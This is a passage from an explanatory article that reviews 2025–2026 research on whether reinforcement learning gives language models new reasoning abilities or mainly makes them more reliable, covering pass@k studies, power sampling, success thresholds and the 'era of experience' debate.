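Other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. In repeated attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

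A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the problems it rarely solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was valid. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

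The researchers also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. These answers were about as probable as the base model's more typical answers, which suggests that the base model could have produced them. This check used only two problems, so it is only weak further support for the main result.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the worked answers of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model, however many attempts each had. Distillation is essentially next-token prediction on better text, so prediction added an ability where reinforcement learning hadn't. However, DeepSeek-R1 had gained its own skill partly from reinforcement learning.

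### Better answers from the base model alone

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose good answers it could already write, a better method of choosing might achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du tried to build such a method using only the base model's probabilities.

Low-temperature sampling sharpens the choice of each token separately. In the earlier chess example, this favoured three knight moves with a probability of 0.15 each over a pawn move with 0.4, because all three began with "N". At a temperature of 0.25, the model would start with "N" about 62 per cent of the time. Karan and Du instead raise the probability of the whole answer to a power:

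new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)⁴

The pawn move then has a weight of 0.0256 and each knight move about 0.0005, so the pawn move is chosen 94 per cent of the time.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible page of reasoning, so the method approximates them. The model writes 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program usually keeps the new version if it is more probable under the base model, and sometimes keeps it even if it is less probable. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. The program uses no information about whether an answer is right.

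These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On the mathematics test, a low temperature alone gave two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and the new method gave 87 per cent. The new method did better than reinforcement learning in programming, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. The method also kept the base model's variety, and with many attempts it solved more problems than the model trained with reinforcement learning. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though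 a later version, *Power-SMC* (2026), runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

This is good evidence that ordinary sampling badly understates what a base model can do. But Karan and Du's method doesn't help much where good answers are rare. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a retest on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0 per cent, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 from 2025, it scored 13.8 per cent, while ordinary sampling scored 9.6. Taking the most probable token each time did almost as well as the method. The method also made the model more likely to repeat itself or stop without an answer. Because it favours probable answers, it can't do much when the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

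### Abilities the starting model didn't show

Other researchers have trained models to solve problems that the models never solved before the training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it in training text. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training, failed every puzzle of one type, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

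Scoring only complete solutions had failed because no attempt ever passed all the tests. The researchers began instead by giving partial credit, so a program that passed three tests out of ten scored 0.3. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model had some chance of producing a complete solution. They then went back to scoring only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. If the researchers had stopped sooner, they would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

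The new skill had limits. In separate tests with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and some new combinations, but they did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, investigated when this happens. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range raised the score on the first attempt but not the score with 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised the score with 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with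 15 to 20 operations, which the models had almost never solved before.

The model also needed a little prior exposure to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, for reinforcement learning to carry the skill over to it. This worked when problems in the new setting made up 1 per cent of the original training text, but not when they made up 0.1 per cent or none.

Experiments on combining skills support the same conclusion. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples with two linked steps learned to solve chains of three to five steps through reinforcement learning, while models that had learned each step only separately didn't improve. *Composition-RL* (2026) used ordinary language models, whose training data probably included many problems with several parts. Training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems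 from 40 to 69 per cent.

### How many successes a model needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) show in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that whether a model can learn something it almost never does depends on how long the training lasts. They trained small models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and after two failures the player should try another tool, such as a hammer. They controlled how often players in the training games switched tools in this way.

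When players switched tools in 1 of 232 such situations or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch. The training made switching even rarer, because using the key still earned most of the rewards. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1 in 232 rate learned to switch.

A simple count predicted which runs would succeed. In a group of N attempts, the chance of at least one success is the same formula as before, so over G groups

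expected successful groups = G × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

A run had a 10% chance of learning the new behaviour with 10 successful groups, meaning groups with at least one successful attempt. The chance rose to 50% with about 35 successful groups and 90% with 80. If each group has 16 attempts and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it takes about 2,200 groups to get 35 successful ones on average. If one in 10,000 succeeds, it takes about 21,900.

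The threshold of 35 changes with the training setup, and these were tiny models playing a simple game. Still, it helps explain Sun and colleagues' long wait. Their model made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. Even if only one in 10,000 had succeeded, the model would have had roughly 35 successes to learn from.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Reinforcement learning seems to have made most released models more reliable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. The trained models improved partly by finishing answers before the token limit and partly by getting problems right more consistently. They rarely solved a problem that their starting models had got wrong in all eight tries. Likewise, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*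 (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that one model answered correctly only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each, its base model solved them all.

Total scores can hide some new abilities, however. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve others. If a model gains five problems and loses eight, its total falls by three, so it seems to have learned nothing new. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve but also make it forget easier ones. The falling totals that Yue and colleagues measured are therefore good evidence of lost variety, but weaker evidence that the models learned nothing new.

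In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the question has no general answer because the answer depends on what the base model can already do. This fits the experiments well. If the base model already solves a problem fairly often, training makes it do so reliably. If it succeeds very rarely, long training or partial credit can produce an ability that nobody would have seen in the base model. If it never succeeds and no partial credit is available, reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from.

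The line between reliability and ability also blurs on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and a base model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. The model would need about 2 × 10²² attempts to expect one success. Training that raises its accuracy to 99.9 per cent per step gives it a 37 per cent chance on each attempt. Such training puts the proof within practical reach, even though the base model could already do each step reliably. Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so the claim that an answer is "already in" the base model is meaningful only for a feasible number of attempts.

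Nearly all the tests above used problems that a model can solve in a few pages, and none used a model anywhere near as capable as the one that produced the Riemann proof. So we can't tell from these tests how much of that proof Claude's base model could have produced.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think human text can't take AI much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. They say that what AI can learn from people's work in fields such as maths and programming is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

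Games are the best evidence for their view. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, trained on no human games. It began with random moves, played against itself and became stronger than any human player.

Yue and colleagues explain why self-play doesn't transfer easily from Go to language. A Go player has at most 361 places to play, whereas a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step. That makes about 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Also, one side wins every game of Go, so even two random players produce a winner to learn from. A model that answered a maths problem with random tokens would almost never be right, so nearly every score would be zero.

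Predicting human text solves this problem by giving a model a rough idea of what a solution looks like, so that some of its attempts succeed and reinforcement learning has something to strengthen. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' count quantifies this dependence on prediction, and the models that needed 1 per cent exposure to a new setting show it as well. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's view, since they expect agents to learn predominantly, not exclusively, from experience. But a superhuman result from a predictor trained with reinforcement learning can't simply count as a success for experience over prediction.

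The base model's habits make reinforcement learning possible, but they may also limit it. Yue and colleagues argue that attempts far from those habits are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps steering the model back to methods it already had. They suggest better ways of exploring, and letting a model revise its work over many rounds of feedback instead of grading a single answer. Alpöge's weeks of work with Claude, with a proof checker to catch mistakes, were much more like this repeated revision than like any of the tests on small models.
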